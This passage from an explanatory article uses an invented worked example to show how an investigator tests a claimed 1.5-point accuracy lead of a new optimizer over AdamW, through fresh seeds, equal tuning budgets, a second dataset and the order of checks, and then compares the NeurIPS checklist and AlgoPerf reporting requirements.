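| Reported scores | 96.4 | 94.9 | 1.5 | |
| Evaluation code | 96.4 | 94.9 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Both scored at the final epoch | 95.9 | 94.9 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ten fresh seeds each | 95.7 | 95.0 | 0.7 | 20 |
| 50 tuning trials for AdamW | 95.7 | 95.5 | 0.2 | 60 |
| Second dataset | 91.0 | 91.1 | −0.1 | 120 |

### What the investigator looks at

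The investigator starts by scoring both saved models with a second, independently written evaluator. Its results match the first evaluator's on all 10,000 images. The investigator also searches the training data for test images and finds none. If the second evaluator had scored the models within 0.55 points of each other, the inquiry would have ended here without any training runs.

The training logs contain the test accuracy after every epoch. The new optimizer's 96.4% is its highest score, from epoch 83, while AdamW's 94.9% is from the last epoch. At the last epoch the new optimizer had 95.9%, which reduces the gap to 1.0 percentage points. That is still above 0.55, so the investigation continues. This check needs no new runs only because the developer kept the logs. Without them, it would take two.

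Next, the investigator writes down ten new seeds and trains both optimizers with their original settings. The new optimizer averages 95.7% and AdamW 95.0%, both with a standard deviation close to 0.2. Some drop was likely, because the reported run was the best one found in a search. The investigator would have stopped here if the average gap had been below 0.19 points. Three AdamW runs would have been enough at this stage, because the gap is 0.7 points and the interval would have been about ±0.3. The other seven have no further use once AdamW has new settings.

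AdamW then gets the same 50 trials that the new optimizer had, with its own search ranges. Its best learning rate turns out to be four times the old one, and ten fresh runs with the new settings average 95.5%. The new optimizer's ten runs still count because its settings haven't changed. The gap is now 0.2, and its 95% interval is

$$0.2 \pm 2.10\times 0.2\times\sqrt{2/10} \;=\; 0.2 \pm 0.19$$

or 0.01 to 0.39. An AdamW average of 95.6% would have ended the inquiry. Ten runs each are also rather few for a lead this small, because they would detect a true lead of 0.2 only about 56% of the time.

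Published leads have disappeared at this step too. Dahl and colleagues describe RAdam, a variant of Adam. Its developers reported in 2020 that it beat Adam run with learning-rate warmup. A year later, Ma and Yarats found that Adam with a well-tuned warmup did as well or slightly better on similar tasks.

Before moving to other data, the investigator compares the two training programs line by line, which requires no training runs. The programs differ only in the optimizer. If the new optimizer's program had also averaged the weights, the investigator would have had to add averaging to AdamW's program and run it ten more times.

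The check on the second dataset takes the most compute, with 100 trials and 20 final runs, because both optimizers need tuning again. The new optimizer is behind by 0.1 ± 0.19 on this dataset, so the investigation of a general lead stops here. Its average lead over both datasets is 0.05 ± 0.13. The lead on the first dataset has a p-value of 0.038, which is above the 0.025 threshold that Holm's correction sets for the smaller of two p-values. If someone cares about that dataset in particular, 30 more runs of each optimizer would narrow the interval there to ±0.09.

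The investigator needed 200 runs to check a claim that took the developer 51 runs to make. Dahl and colleagues complain about this imbalance, writing that the least careful experiments take the least effort and tend to produce the most impressive results.

### Why the order of the checks matters

It's tempting to conclude from the table that 0.3 points of the original gap were luck and 0.5 were unequal tuning. But these shares depend on the order of the checks. Suppose that the investigator had tuned AdamW before running fresh seeds. AdamW's score would then also come from the best of 50 trials, and that trial would probably be lucky too. If it scored 95.7%, or 0.2 above its true average, the gaps would be:

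| | AdamW with old settings | AdamW after 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| One run each | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Average of ten fresh runs | 0.7 | 0.2 |

If fresh seeds come first, they remove 0.3 of the lead and tuning removes 0.5. If tuning comes first, it removes 0.8 and fresh seeds remove nothing, because luck had inflated both winners' scores by the same amount. The final lead is 0.2 in either order. The gain from sharding Muon similarly depended on the order in the test by Kasimbeg and colleagues. The verdict should therefore give the final lead, and mention how much each step removed only together with the order of the steps.

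The order can also change when the investigator stops. If the investigator had tuned first, the gap between single runs would have been 0.2, well within the 0.55 that chance could produce. The investigator would then have stopped after 50 runs without learning whether a small lead existed.

The evaluation code comes first in any case. For the other checks, cost is a good guide. Suppose check A takes $c_A$ runs and ends the inquiry with probability $p_A$, and likewise for B. If the checks are independent, doing A first is cheaper on average when

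$$c_A+(1-p_A)\,c_B \;<\; c_B+(1-p_B)\,c_A, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \frac{p_A}{c_A}>\frac{p_B}{c_B}$$

If the tuning check takes 60 runs and ends half of all inquiries, and the test on a second dataset takes 120 runs and ends 60% of them, then starting with the tuning check takes 120 runs on average, compared with 144 when starting with the second dataset.

### The same reported scores with a real lead

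Now suppose that the developer reports the same 96.4% and 94.9%, but the lead is real. The investigator makes the same checks and sees different results:

| Observation | Lead mostly disappears | Lead survives |
|---|---|---|
| New optimizer at the final epoch | 95.9% | 96.3% |
| New optimizer, ten fresh seeds | 95.7% | 96.2% |
| AdamW after 50 trials | 95.5% | 95.2% |
| AdamW's best learning rate | Four times the old one | Close to the old one |
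| Lead on the first dataset | 0.2 ± 0.19 | 1.0 ± 0.19 |
| Lead on the second dataset | −0.1 ± 0.19 | 0.7 ± 0.19 |

Even here, a third of the reported gap disappears. The lead differs between the datasets by 0.3 points, the same amount that reversed the order in the first version, but here it only changes the size of the lead.

*What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (2026) found a similar pattern in benchmarks for programs that locate the cause of a failure in large software systems. When a method's overall lead was larger than the spread of its leads across the systems tested, the method led on every system. Most smaller leads reversed on at least one system.

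Because the lead survived, an independent re-run is also worthwhile, though it would have been wasted effort in the first version. A second team writes its own training program and evaluator, trains each optimizer ten times on the first dataset, and finds a lead of 0.9 ± 0.19.

On the second dataset, one of the new optimizer's ten final runs diverged and ended at 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. The 0.7-point lead comes from the nine runs that finished, which averaged 91.8% against AdamW's 91.1%. Including the failed run would lower the new optimizer's average to 83.6%, 7.5 points below AdamW's. The verdict therefore gives both the lead among finished runs and the number of failures. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* also found that the treatment of failed outputs, and the number of cases used as the divisor, could change a benchmark's conclusions without causing an error message.

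### Writing the verdict

For the first version, the investigator could write:

> We found no general lead for the new optimizer. On the first dataset it scored 95.7% and AdamW 95.5%, a lead of 0.20 points (95% interval 0.01 to 0.39). On the second, its lead was −0.10 points (−0.29 to 0.09). The results apply to one network trained for 100 epochs and scored at the last epoch. Each optimizer had 50 tuning trials and ten final runs per dataset. Of the new optimizer's tuning trials, 9 diverged on the first dataset and 8 on the second, compared with 6 and 5 of AdamW's. All 40 final runs finished. The total of 251 runs includes the developer's 51 and ten runs of AdamW with its old settings. The reported gap of 1.5 points came from comparing the tuned new optimizer's best epoch with untuned AdamW's last epoch.

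If the lead survives, the verdict becomes:

The new optimizer beat AdamW by 1.00 points on the first dataset (95% interval 0.81 to 1.19) and by 0.70 on the second (0.51 to 0.89, finished runs only). A second team using its own code found a lead of 0.90 on the first dataset (0.71 to 1.09). These results apply to one network trained for 100 epochs and scored at the last epoch. Both optimizers were given the same number of epochs, not the same training time. Each had 50 tuning trials and ten final runs per dataset. On the first dataset, 7 of the new optimizer's tuning trials and 6 of AdamW's diverged. On the second, 9 of the new optimizer's and 5 of AdamW's did. One of the new optimizer's 30 final runs diverged, on the second dataset, and none of AdamW's did. The investigation took 271 runs in total, including the developer's 51 and ten runs of AdamW with its old settings.

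One failure in 30 runs is compatible with a true failure rate from about 0.1% to 17%. Someone planning a single expensive run may care more about that range than about the lead.

### What reporting checklists require

Authors who submit to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) have to answer a checklist of 16 questions with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and a short justification. The organisers reject papers that leave out the checklist. But "no" is acceptable if the authors justify it, for example by explaining that error bars would take too much compute.

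The developer's original claim could pass this checklist. The developer could answer "no" to the question on error bars, or could even answer "yes" and report the error from testing on only 10,000 images. The 1.5-point gap would then look like five standard errors, although the developer had not repeated the training with either optimizer. NeurIPS does ask authors to state which source of variation their error bars measure, so a careful reader could notice the problem.

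NeurIPS also asks how the authors chose their hyperparameters, but it doesn't ask whether each method had the same tuning budget. Authors should disclose whether the project used more compute than the reported experiments, for instance on failed ones, but they don't have to list the failures. The NeurIPS (2026) main-track handbook encourages authors to submit training and evaluation code that reviewers can run. Such code would help with the first two checks in the invented case.

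NAACL's *Reproducibility Checklist*, an older form from a 2021 conference on language processing, would have brought a reader closer to the verdicts above. It called for the exact number of training and evaluation runs, the limits of each hyperparameter's range and the rule for choosing the winner. Those answers would have shown that the new optimizer had 50 trials and AdamW had one.

In *standard error of what now*, Recht (2025) objects that nobody has explained whether NeurIPS's statistical rules improve research. The invented case partly supports this objection. The details of the interval hardly matter, since using a multiplier of 1.96 instead of 2.10 would change ±0.19 to ±0.18. Most of the false lead came from the choice of epoch and the unequal tuning, which error bars can't reveal. But an interval is still needed to tell whether the remaining 0.2 points are more than noise.

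AlgoPerf relies much less on what entrants report. They submit code, and MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* confirms that the organisers ran every entry in the first competition themselves and published the training logs. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that, under external tuning, each entry got five trials per workload instead of the 20 planned in 2023. The score was still the median of five repeats, so an entry had to reach the target in at least three of them. On ResNet-50, three entries reached it in only one or two repeats, so they got no credit. The current version of AlgoPerf uses three repeats.

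| Part of the verdict | NeurIPS checklist | AlgoPerf |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Authors describe the setup and its limits | The rules fix workloads, targets and hardware |
| Interval | Error bars, or a reason for omitting them | None on the leaderboard score |
| Tuning budgets | How authors chose the settings | Equal within each ruleset |
| Number of runs | No minimum | Equal within each ruleset |
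| Failed runs | Whether unreported experiments used extra compute | Results tables mark missed targets |

Scoring one externally tuned entry in AlgoPerf's first competition took 350 training runs and about 3,469 hours on a machine with eight GPUs. According to MLCommons' *Highlight rolling leaderboard*, developers can now submit at any time, but the organisers choose which entries to run for free, depending on available resources and how promising a method looks. The developers of most new optimizers will therefore still have to report their own tuning. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues ask them to publish a recommended search space and a tuning procedure that users can adapt to their budget.
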